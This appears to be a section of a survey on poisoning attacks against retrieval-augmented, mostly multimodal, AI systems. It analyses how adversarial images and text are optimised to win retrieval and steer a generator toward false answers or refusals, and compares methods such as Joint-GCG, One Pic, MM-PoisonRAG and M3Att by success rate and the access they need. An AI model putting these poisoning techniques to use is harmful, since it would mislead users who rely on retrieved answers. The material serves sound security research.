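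### One step, two losses

The attacker wants to lower both the retrieval loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ and the generation loss $\mathcal{L}_G$, whose gradients with respect to the pixels are $g_R$ and $g_G$. The goals conflict at a given picture when the small change that lowers one loss fastest raises the other. This happens when the inner product of $g_R$ and $g_G$ is negative, so the angle between them is more than 90°. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines conflict the same way for networks trained on several tasks.

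A small change $d$ to the pixels changes each loss by about $g \cdot d$. A weighted gradient step is $d = -\eta(\lambda_R g_R + \lambda_G g_G)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_R \approx -\eta\big(\lambda_R \|g_R\|^2 + \lambda_G\, g_R \cdot g_G\big), \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_G \approx -\eta\big(\lambda_G \|g_G\|^2 + \lambda_R\, g_R \cdot g_G\big).$$

The squared lengths of the gradients are never negative, so each goal's gradient always helps that goal. When the inner product of the two gradients is negative, each gradient also hurts the other goal.

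Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with $g_R = (3, 0)$ and $g_G = (-2, 1)$. The squared lengths are 9 and 5, and the inner product is −6. With a retrieval weight of 1 and a generation weight of $w$,

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_R \approx -\eta(9 - 6w), \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_G \approx -\eta(5w - 6).$$

The retrieval loss falls only if $w$ is below 1.5, and the generation loss only if $w$ is above 1.2. The last two columns below show what happens if the attacker keeps only the sign of each component of the combined gradient, as One Pic does.

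| Generation weight | Combined gradient | Retrieval loss | Generation loss | Retrieval loss, sign step | Generation loss, sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −3η | +1η | −3η | +1η |
| 1.3 | (0.4, 1.3) | −1.2η | −0.5η | −3η | +1η |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | +3η | −4η | +3η | −3η |

The weighted total falls in every row, so an attacker who watches only the total won't notice that one goal is losing ground.

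Some weight helps both goals unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The highest such weight divided by the lowest is $1/\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. Here the angle is about 153° and the ratio is 1.25. At 120° the ratio would be 4, so the weight could be chosen much less precisely. The gradients also change as the picture changes, so a fixed pair of weights, such as One Pic's 2 for retrieval and 1 for generation, may work at one step and fail at another.

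With sign-based steps, there may be no weight that lowers both losses. In this example, a plain step at a weight of 1.3 lowers both, but a sign step moves both pixels equally and raises the generation loss. No other weight makes a sign step lower both. FAIRP uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient, so its steps also depart from the formula.

Clipping can have a similar effect. If the second pixel has already reached its limit, only the first can move, and its gradients are 3 for retrieval and −2 for generation. No weight can help both goals. With a weight of 1.3, the retrieval loss still falls by 1.2η, but the generation loss rises by 0.8η. A real picture has many thousands of pixel values, so a few clipped ones matter little, but more of them reach the limit as the optimisation goes on. Two goals that were compatible at the start may therefore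 conflict later.

### When a conflict does damage

An attack can still succeed when its two gradients conflict. Yu and colleagues point out that the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the summed loss. They argue that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the step lower one loss less and raise the other more than the gradients alone would suggest.

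Their remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, $g_R$ becomes (0.6, 1.2) and $g_G$ becomes (0, 1). A step along their sum lowers the retrieval loss by 1.8η and the generation loss by 1.0η, without a search for a weight.

*DRIFT* (2026) tested PCGrad on pixels, though not on a retrieval system. The attack places one adversarial patch in a robot-control model's view and targets several steps of the process that generates an action. With three target steps, simply summing the gradients succeeded 92% of the time and PCGrad 100%. With five, the rates were 77% and 100%, and with ten, 14.9% and 30.9%. Goals that share pixels can therefore weaken each other badly, and better handling of the gradients can recover some of the loss.

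PCGrad isn't always reliable. *Recon* (2023) found that methods like it made conflicts only slightly less frequent in network training, and sometimes made them more frequent. DRIFT's goals also all concern one model, whereas a retriever and a generator are two.

### A weighted sum or a constraint

A weighted sum keeps rewarding similarity after an entry has safely made the top $k$. The attacker could instead optimise the answer and treat retrieval as a requirement:

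$$\min_x\ \mathcal{L}_G(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(q, x) \ge b + m,$$

where $b$ is the score the entry has to beat and $m$ is a safety margin. The perturbation budget applies as before.

Suppose a picture must score above 0.30 to be retrieved, and the attacker has two candidates. Picture A scores 0.45 and gives the false answer a probability of 0.40. Picture B scores 0.32 and gives it a probability of 0.90. B is better, since both would be retrieved. If the attacker minimizes the weighted sum $\lambda_R(1 - s) - \log p$, where $s$ is the retrieval score and $p$ is the probability of the false answer, B has the lower loss when $\lambda_R$ is 2, but A does when it is 10. If the attacker instead maximizes $p$ among pictures that beat 0.30 by at least 0.01, the result is B, and no weight is needed.

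In the two-pixel example, the attacker can follow the generation gradient alone while the picture's similarity is above the retrieval threshold. The generation loss falls by 5η and the retrieval loss rises by 6η, which moves the similarity closer to the threshold. Once the picture reaches the threshold, the attacker removes the part of the step that would lower similarity, leaving a step along (0, 1). The generation loss then falls by 1η and the retrieval loss doesn't change. A weighted sum would take a step in the same direction at $w = 1.5$, so using the constraint is equivalent to resetting the weight each time the gradients change.

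Constraining one loss can also lead to a compromise that no fixed weighting of the two losses would produce. Suppose three pictures have retrieval and generation losses of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). One of the two extreme pictures will have a lower weighted total than the middle one, whatever the weights. But if the attacker minimizes generation loss among pictures with a retrieval loss of at most 0.7, the middle picture is the best option.

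The drawback is that the attacker has to know $b$, which depends on the genuine entries and on the question's wording. A universal attack would need one constraint per question, and there may be no picture that satisfies them all, whereas a weighted sum still gives a partial result. The published attacks use both approaches. MM-MEPA has a version of each, and FAIRP puts a margin inside a weighted sum.

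### Joint optimisation in text-only retrieval

The most direct comparison of joint and separate optimisation comes from text-only RAG. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) starts from a PoisonedRAG document, which contains the question and a false passage, and adds 32 tokens that the attacker can change. It extends GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses gradients to propose token swaps, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The attacker has white-box access to both the retriever and the generator.

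For text, the retriever's and generator's gradients are awkward to combine because the two models have different vocabularies. Each gradient indicates how much each token in its own model's vocabulary would help at each position. Wang and colleagues train a small network to map the generator's token embeddings into the retriever's space, using the tokens the two vocabularies share as training data. They then express every retriever token as a weighted mix of generator tokens, which lets them convert the retriever's gradient into scores for the generator's tokens. Preparing a pair of models takes about two hours on one graphics card, and the attacker can reuse the result.

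The models may also split the same text in different places. Suppose the retriever splits "Belmont" into "Bel" and "mont", while the generator splits it into "Belm" and "ont". If a swap has a gradient of 0.6 at "Bel" and 0.2 at "mont", the method assigns 0.6 to each of the first three letters and 0.2 to each of the last four. It then averages the letters' values within each generator token, which gives (3 × 0.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.5 for "Belm" and 0.2 for "ont".

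The joint loss is $(1 - \alpha)\mathcal{L}_G + \alpha\mathcal{L}_R$, with a weight that depends on how secure the document's rank is:

$$\alpha = 1 - \sigma(P), \qquad P = \frac{s_p - s_0}{D},$$

where $s_p$ is the planted document's score, $s_0$ is the best genuine score, $D$ is the average gap between neighbouring results, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the planted document leads by two average gaps, retrieval gets a weight of 0.12. If it trails by one, the weight rises to 0.73. This makes the weighted sum behave more like a constraint. (The 2025 preprint prints the formula the other way round, which would put most of the effort into retrieval just when the document is already ahead.)

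As published, the loss function sets the generation loss to zero whenever the planted document drops out of the top results. A swap that pushes the document out could therefore get a lower loss than one that keeps it in. The document was still retrieved almost every time, so either such swaps were rare or the code handles them differently.

### What joint optimisation gained

The tests used two retrievers, two generators and 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each question had one planted document, and the retriever returned five documents. One baseline applied GCG to the generator alone. The other, LIAR, split the 32 tokens equally between the retriever and the generator and optimised each half in turn, eight steps at a time. The table shows averages over the twelve combinations of benchmark, retriever and generator after 64 steps. "Success" means end-to-end success, and the last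 column is a rough steering rate.

| Method | Planted document retrieved | Success | Success divided by retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on the generator only | 89.1% | 86.0% | 97% |
| LIAR, alternating | 98.7% | 91.4% | 93% |
| Joint-GCG | 99.7% | 95.1% | 95% |

Without any optimisation, success averaged 43.6%. Compared with the generator-only attack, Joint-GCG raised the retrieval rate by more than ten percentage points and seems to have lost little, if any, of its ability to change the answer. The largest gains in success, 25 points, came in two settings where the generator-only attack succeeded at retrieval for only 72% or 73% of questions.

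That shortfall in retrieval doesn't necessarily mean the two goals conflict. On the MS MARCO benchmark with the BGE retriever, the search found the unoptimised document for 70% of questions, the version optimised only for the generator for about 74%, and the version optimised for both goals for 99%. Optimising for the generator alone hadn't damaged retrieval, but it had improved it only slightly, and most of the gain came from adding a retrieval goal.

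Joint-GCG's advantage over LIAR may be mostly speed. LIAR uses half its steps on each model, and when Wang and colleagues gave it 128 steps, its average success rate with the Contriever retriever rose from 91.6% to 94.8%. In the same comparison, Joint-GCG reached 95.5% with 64 steps. With 100 questions per benchmark, a gap of less than one point could easily be due to chance.

The ablations show which parts of the method matter. All use Contriever, and the figures are averages over the three benchmarks and two generators:

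| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full Joint-GCG | 95.6% |
| No retriever gradient, but retrieval still counts when choosing among swaps | 94.6% |
| Retriever gradient, but retrieval doesn't count when choosing | 92.3% |
| GCG on the generator only | 85.0% |

The attacker keeps nearly all of the improvement by proposing swaps with the generator's gradient alone and then checking each one against both models. Adding the retriever's gradient, translated between the two models' vocabularies, raises the success rate by about one percentage point, and a poor translation can lower it. On Natural Questions with Llama 3, the attack succeeded 91% of the time without the retriever's gradient, 92% with the full method, and 81% with a simpler way of aligning the gradients.

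Wang and colleagues also compared the adaptive weight with several fixed ones, and it did as well as or better than all of them.

One planted document can also target several questions. For three groups of 25 questions that share a trigger word, Joint-GCG reached 88%, 92% and 96%, while Phantom, a method that optimises for the two models in sequence, reached 80%, 84% and 88%. The difference is two questions in each group, and the results come from a single run.

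### Edits that ignore retrieval

Edits made only to steer the generator can make a document less likely to be retrieved. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks that alter a product's description so that a shopping assistant recommends the product. Earlier tests had put the altered description straight into the generator's context, but Yin and colleagues put it back into the product database and reran the search.

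The test products were ones that the system retrieved before the attack but that its reranker placed last out of ten. After the edit, the search still found 79.9% of them on average. Adding a fixed instruction aimed at the generator reduced retrieval the most, with keyword search still finding 50.5% of the products and embedding search 68.0%. With persuasive text that a language model had refined over several rounds, the search still found between 87% and 98.5%. For products that started in sixth place, the average was 88.5%.

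The fixed instruction has little to do with the product, so using it to steer the generator weakens the match between description and query. None of the seven attacks tried to limit this effect. The results for the persuasive text suggest that an attacker can often keep most of the retrieval success while steering the generator. Joint-GCG's documents have a further advantage because they contain a copy of the question, which the attacker never has to change.

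### Two models, one grid of pixels

For images, the attacker can add the retriever's and generator's gradients directly, even if the two models don't share a vocabulary. Both models start from the same picture, so each gradient has one number per pixel value.

The two models process the picture differently. One may shrink it to 224 by 224 pixels while the other uses a higher resolution, and they may divide it into patches of different sizes. The attacker handles this by computing each model's gradient through that model's resizing and patching, back to the original picture. Saving the finished image rounds its pixel values to whole numbers, which can slightly weaken the attack.

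The conflict might even be smaller when the retriever and generator process images at different resolutions. Suppose the retriever averages each 4 by 4 block of pixels into one. A pattern that brightens some pixels in a block and darkens others by the same total amount has no effect on the retriever, but a generator that reads the full-size picture may respond to it. The attacker could then use fine detail to change the answer and broader changes to win retrieval, within the perturbation budget.

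A shared grid doesn't put the losses on a common scale, though. Shereen and colleagues also optimise one page against several models by adding up the models' losses. In an earlier version, a universal page made for CLIP, GME and two generators ranked first under CLIP for 90% of questions, and SmolVLM gave the exact refusal for 95%. When they added ColPali's loss, these figures fell to 25% and roughly 55%, and the page still never ranked first under ColPali. ColPali's loss may have conflicted with the others, or its larger scores may have dominated the sum.

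### Failures that look like conflict

A joint attack can fail at retrieval because the retriever is hard to fool, even if the two goals don't conflict. Dropping the generation loss and optimising for retrieval alone tests for this. If the attack still fails, the generation loss isn't the cause. One Pic's universal attack on ColPali probably failed for this reason. Conflict is a more plausible explanation for its ColPali pages aimed at a few questions, which steered the answers only weakly.

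A poisoned entry can be retrieved and still fail to change the answer because of competing evidence in the context. It may produce the false answer when it is alone there, but not when it appears beside genuine entries. In a test of Joint-GCG, Wang and colleagues optimised their poisoned documents against invented neighbouring documents instead of the ones the system actually retrieves. Contriever still retrieved every poisoned document, but the attack's success rate with Llama 3 on MS MARCO fell from 94% to 62%.

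A stealth limit can stop an attacker from achieving both goals even when their gradients don't conflict. Suppose retrieval requires changing one pixel by 8 units and the false answer requires changing another by 8 units, so the gradients are at right angles. With a limit of 6 units per pixel, both goals fail. With a limit of 10 units on the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares), the attacker can achieve either goal alone but not both, because together they need about 11.3 units. A per-pixel limit, which most of the image attacks use, doesn't create this trade-off between different pixels.

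Wang and colleagues tested a stealth limit for text by rejecting any swap that made a document read less naturally than ordinary MS MARCO passages. With Contriever and Qwen2, the search still retrieved all of the altered documents, but the attack's success rate fell from 96% without the limit to 73% with it. But the limited version ran for 32 steps instead of 64, so the limit may explain only part of the drop.

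### The missing multimodal test

No published multimodal study appears to isolate the effect of joint optimisation by comparing it with separate optimisation of the same pixels under the same limits. In the closest experiment, Ju and colleagues tested the attack with and without the caption-preservation loss. The loss barely affected the attack's success, but it isn't meant to steer an answer. Yang and colleagues' ablation removes either the optimised image or the rewritten report, but the attacker already makes these two separately.

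The steering rate stays steady in Ha and colleagues' local attack, and retrieval and steering are nearly independent in Vis-Poison. These results are even less direct evidence about whether the two goals conflict, because neither attack optimises pixels for both.

A proper test would optimise the same starting pictures for retrieval alone, for the answer alone, for one goal and then the other, and for both together, with the same budget and number of steps each time. It would measure how often each picture changes the answer, first with the planted entry alone in the context and then with genuine entries present. If the picture optimised for both goals together did worse on each goal than the picture optimised for that goal alone, competing evidence and a retriever that is hard to fool couldn't explain the loss.

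Recording the angle between the gradients would help, but a negative inner product wouldn't prove that conflict caused the loss. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) describes a stronger method for models trained both to understand and to generate images. It removes a chosen fraction of one gradient's component along the other. Raising that fraction gradually reduces the conflict, so experimenters can check whether the trade-off shrinks too. The same procedure would work on the pixels of a poisoned page.

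## What attackers can do with and without access to the models

Optimising one picture both to win retrieval and to change the answer requires gradients from the retriever and the generator, and few attackers will have both. Most of the other attacks need less access. In the table, "gradients" means white-box access, and "scores" means the attacker can obtain similarity scores but not gradients. A dash marks a component that the tested systems didn't have.

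| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Captioner | Generator | Knowledge of the question | Control | Planted entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-MRAG, dirty-label | None | – | – | None | Exact photograph and question | Image and text | 5 per question |
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label | Gradients | – | – | None | Exact photograph and question | Image and text | 5 per question |
| Spa-VLM | Gradients | Gradients | – | None | Question and kind of photograph | Image and text | 5 per question |
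| MM-PoisonRAG, LPA-BB | None | None | – | None | Question | Image and text | 1 per question |
| MM-PoisonRAG, LPA-Rt | Gradients | None | – | None | Question | Image and text | 1 per question |
| MM-PoisonRAG, GPA-Rt | Gradients | None | – | None | A set of questions | Image and text | 5 in total |
| MM-PoisonRAG, GPA-RtRrGen | Gradients | Gradients | – | Gradients | A set of questions | Image and text | 1 in total |
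| M3Att | Gradients or scores | – | – | None | None, but a sample of similar images | Image and text | 40 in total |
| One Pic | Gradients | – | – | Gradients | Target questions or a typical sample | Image | 1 in total |
| Vis-Poison | None | – | None | None | Question, roughly | Image | 1 per question |
| MM-MEPA | Scores | – | – | None | Question | Text | 1 per question |
| FAIRP | Gradients | – | Gradients | None | Photograph and question, or their category | Image | 3 per question or category |

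The attacks that need no access to any model all plant separate entries for each known question. Every attack that reuses an entry for many questions needs the retriever's gradients or scores.

Calling an attack "black-box" obscures most of these differences unless it's clear which component is the black box. Liu and colleagues present Poisoned-MRAG as an attack on black-box generators. This is true of both versions, but the clean-label version needs the retriever's parameters. FAIRP doesn't use the generator either, but it needs gradients from the retriever's image encoder and from the captioning model. An attacker without access to the captioning model could drop the caption-preservation loss and still displace evidence, though more of the captions would change.

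White-box access to a retriever can be easy to get. CLIP, ColPali and GME are public, so an attacker who learns which one a system uses can download it. Generators are more often commercial models with secret parameters.

### Moving a poisoned image to another model

An attacker who doesn't know the retriever can optimise an image against a substitute retriever and hope it also works on the real one. This is called transfer, and it mostly fails for pixel perturbations.

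In an earlier version of One Pic, Shereen and colleagues tested universal pages on models other than the ones they were made for. One page was made for CLIP as the retriever and SmolVLM as the generator. When Qwen replaced SmolVLM, the page still ranked first for every question, but the similarity of Qwen's replies to the intended refusal was −0.02. When ColPali replaced CLIP, ColPali never retrieved the page, although SmolVLM still gave the refusal if it received the page.

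The same test for the single-question attack is harder to interpret. With a different generator, similarity to the false answer fell from about 1.00 to between 0.37 and 0.60. Those scores may not indicate partial success, since a correct answer may share much of its wording with the false one. The reported retrieval rate was zero even with the original retriever, which had ranked the page first in the main experiment. Some of the top-five rates are 5%, which is impossible for a single target question, so the retrieval figures probably describe the 20 test questions that the page was not meant to affect.

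Optimising against several models at once gave better results, especially for steering. The universal page made for CLIP, GME and both generators worked well on CLIP and SmolVLM, and it made Qwen give the exact refusal for every question. GME never ranked this page first, but the extra models didn't cause that failure, because GME didn't rank a page made for it alone first either. Adding ColPali to the optimisation weakened the page's retrieval under CLIP and its effect on SmolVLM, but Qwen still gave the refusal at least 95% of the time.

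With only one target question, a page made for CLIP, GME and both generators worked in all four retriever-generator combinations. Adding ColPali again weakened the attack somewhat, as the page no longer ranked first under GME but still reached the top five. In this test, the similarity of SmolVLM's output to the false answer was 1.00 with CLIP as retriever and 0.05 with ColPali, which is puzzling because the page ranked first under both, so SmolVLM should have received the same input.

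All of these multi-model pages were tested only on models they had been optimised for. An attacker who can narrow the system down to a few public models could make one page that works on all of them, at least for a single question, but the tests don't show whether it would work on other models.

Ha and colleagues report strong transfer for their local attack, but their comparison with plain pictures shows that most of what transferred was the picture's subject. On MultimodalQA without a reranker, a picture optimised against CLIP was retrieved for 88.8% of questions under CLIP and 52.8% under OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP. The plain picture, with no optimisation, was retrieved for 36.0% and 44.8%. The perturbation therefore added almost 53 points under CLIP and eight under OpenCLIP, where the gain amounts to ten questions out of 125 and could be chance.

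The global attack transferred less well, and Ha and colleagues found that its embeddings shift considerably from one retriever to another. Its picture starts as random noise, so it has no relevant subject to get it retrieved if the perturbation stops working. FAIRP's pictures have a subject, but the attacker chooses one unrelated to the question. When Ju and colleagues tested them on a different retriever, a poisoned image reached the top three for only 3% of questions.

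A perturbation designed for one retriever can be useless on another. Suppose that raising each of four pixels by one unit changes retriever A's score by 3, −2, 1 and −4 points, and retriever B's by 2, 3, −2 and −3. An attacker who moves each pixel one unit in the direction that raises A's score gains 10 points under A. The same changes gain 2 − 3 − 2 + 3 = 0 points under B, although B is just as sensitive to pixel changes overall. If the attacker instead moves each pixel in the direction that raises the sum of the two scores, the gains are 4 points under A and 10 under B, so covering both models weakens the attack on A.

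Two good retrievers can respond differently to faint patterns like this, because the patterns have no meaning and training doesn't make the models treat them alike. Their results must still mostly match on whether a picture shows chairs if both are to be useful for search.

### Estimating gradients from scores

M3Att's black-box version doesn't rely on transfer. The attacker works on the real retriever but estimates the gradient from similarity scores. Each estimate adds a small random pattern $u_k$ to the image $x$, then subtracts it, and compares the two scores:

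$$\nabla_x s \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{s(x + \sigma u_k) - s(x - \sigma u_k)}{2\sigma}\, u_k.$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the image's embedding and the centre of the target group, $n$ is the number of patterns and $\sigma$ sets their strength. If $s$ is 0.412 with a pattern added and 0.408 with it subtracted, and $\sigma$ is 0.01, the slope along that pattern is 0.2. The attacker weights each pattern by its slope, averages the weighted patterns and takes a step of projected gradient descent.

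Yang and colleagues plot retrieval rates for both levels of access and describe them as comparable for all their retrievers, on both chest X-rays and tissue samples. They don't say which version of the attack produced their more detailed retrieval figures, such as the 75.9% top-five rate on IU-XRay. Without gradients, making one image took about 4.4 minutes, and making the full set of 40 took about three hours.

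The attack still needs many similarity scores from the retriever for the attacker's own images. A person using a hospital's system would normally see only an answer and perhaps the retrieved images, so the attacker would need something like an embedding service that the hospital also uses. If the batch size of 16 given in the paper is the number of patterns per estimate, 500 steps take 16,000 scores for one image and 640,000 for all 40. The provider might well notice that many requests for scores.

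### How much retriever access is worth

MM-PoisonRAG is the best place to measure the value of retriever access, because its two local attacks start from the same picture and caption. These are the results on MultimodalQA with CLIP as the retriever, in per cent. In each row one model does the answering and, where there is a reranker, the reranking too:

| System | Retrieved, no access | Success, no access | Retrieved, retriever gradients | Success, retriever gradients |
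|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no reranker | 36.0 | 22.4 | 88.8 | 56.8 |
| LLaVA, reranker sees captions | 55.2 | 40.0 | 74.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, no reranker | 36.0 | 26.4 | 88.8 | 55.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, reranker sees captions | 68.8 | 46.4 | 75.2 | 49.6 |

Without a reranker, access to the retriever more than doubles the attack's success rate. With a reranker, the advantage shrinks from 34 points to 9 for LLaVA and from 29 points to 3 for Qwen. Reranking makes the plain pair more successful and the optimised pair less so, as explained earlier. These rerankers were apparently not tuned for the task.

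Access also helps little when retrieval isn't the main obstacle. On WebQA with LLaVA and no reranker, optimisation raised the retrieval rate from 58.1% to 99.8%, but raised the success rate only from 19.4% to 23.0%.

Planting more entries can partly make up for having less access to the models. With LLaVA and caption reranking, the global attack that plants five entries and uses only the retriever's gradients cut MultimodalQA accuracy from 56.8% to 8.8%. The version that plants one entry and uses all three models' gradients cut it to 18.4%. On WebQA, the one-entry version was stronger, cutting accuracy from 26.4% to 0.3%, while the five-entry version cut it to 12.7%. This is probably because only the one-entry version can force a useless reply.

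The five-entry attack can also use a caption instead of the reranker's gradients. The caption says that the picture is relevant to any question. Five other wordings worked as well. But the reranker usually had only planted entries to choose from, so the tests don't show whether the caption made a difference.

### Working without gradients

An attacker without access to the models can change the answer by writing something false and plausible. Liu and colleagues revised their descriptions with GPT-4o and tested them on eight generators. Their clean-label attack on InfoSeek succeeded 86% to 94% of the time, depending on the generator. The rate was 86% on GPT-4o, tied for the lowest, so the text evidently didn't depend on a quirk of the model used to write it.

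However, the attacker has to control a text field, and any moderator or fact-checker can read the falsehood. The attack's success also depends on how well the caption is written. When the small open model Mistral-7B replaced GPT-4 as the caption writer in MM-PoisonRAG, the best success rate without access fell by about half, to 21.6%. With retriever access, it fell by only about a fifth, to 45.6%. The image generator draws the picture from the caption, so a poor caption can also hurt retrieval, though optimising the picture can repair some of that damage.

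Copying the user's photograph is the most reliable way to win retrieval when the search compares photographs. The attacker must have the exact photograph and control the text, and a reviewer may notice that the two don't match.

Generated pictures are a poor replacement for the user's photograph in that kind of system. When Liu and colleagues paired their false descriptions with matching generated pictures, without copying the photograph or the question, the retrieval score was 0.01 on InfoSeek and 0.03 on OVEN. A variant modelled on PoisonedRAG, which puts the question in front of the text, still scored only 0.05 and 0.29. The plain pictures in MM-PoisonRAG did far better because the search compared them with a typed question. A generated picture of a chair matches the word "chair", but a picture generated to fit a false answer may look nothing like the user's photograph.

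An attacker who has no text field to poison can print the false claim on a page or build it into a photograph. In the earlier version of One Pic, pages drawn by GPT-4o for one known question ranked first under all three retrievers, and the replies' similarity to the false answer ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. Anyone who opens such a page can read the false claim.

Vis-Poison's edited photographs are less conspicuous, since only someone who knows the pub would notice that the pipes are the wrong colour. But the attacker needs a suitable photograph for each question, and the method can change only facts that a photograph shows. Ju and colleagues also say that a reworded question generally needs a new edit. This claim seems too strong, because black pipes support the same false answer however the user asks about their colour.

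Pixel perturbations have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can work without a text field and cover many questions, and a person may not see them, but they depend on particular models. The global pictures in MM-PoisonRAG are easier to spot, because they start as noise and would probably look odd to a person at once.

More access to the models doesn't necessarily make an attack easier or harder to detect automatically. Ha and colleagues tested a detector that combines signs of unnatural text and image perturbation. When set to flag 5% of genuine entries, it caught 10.4% of the plain local entries, 7.2% of the optimised ones and at most 4.0% of the global ones.
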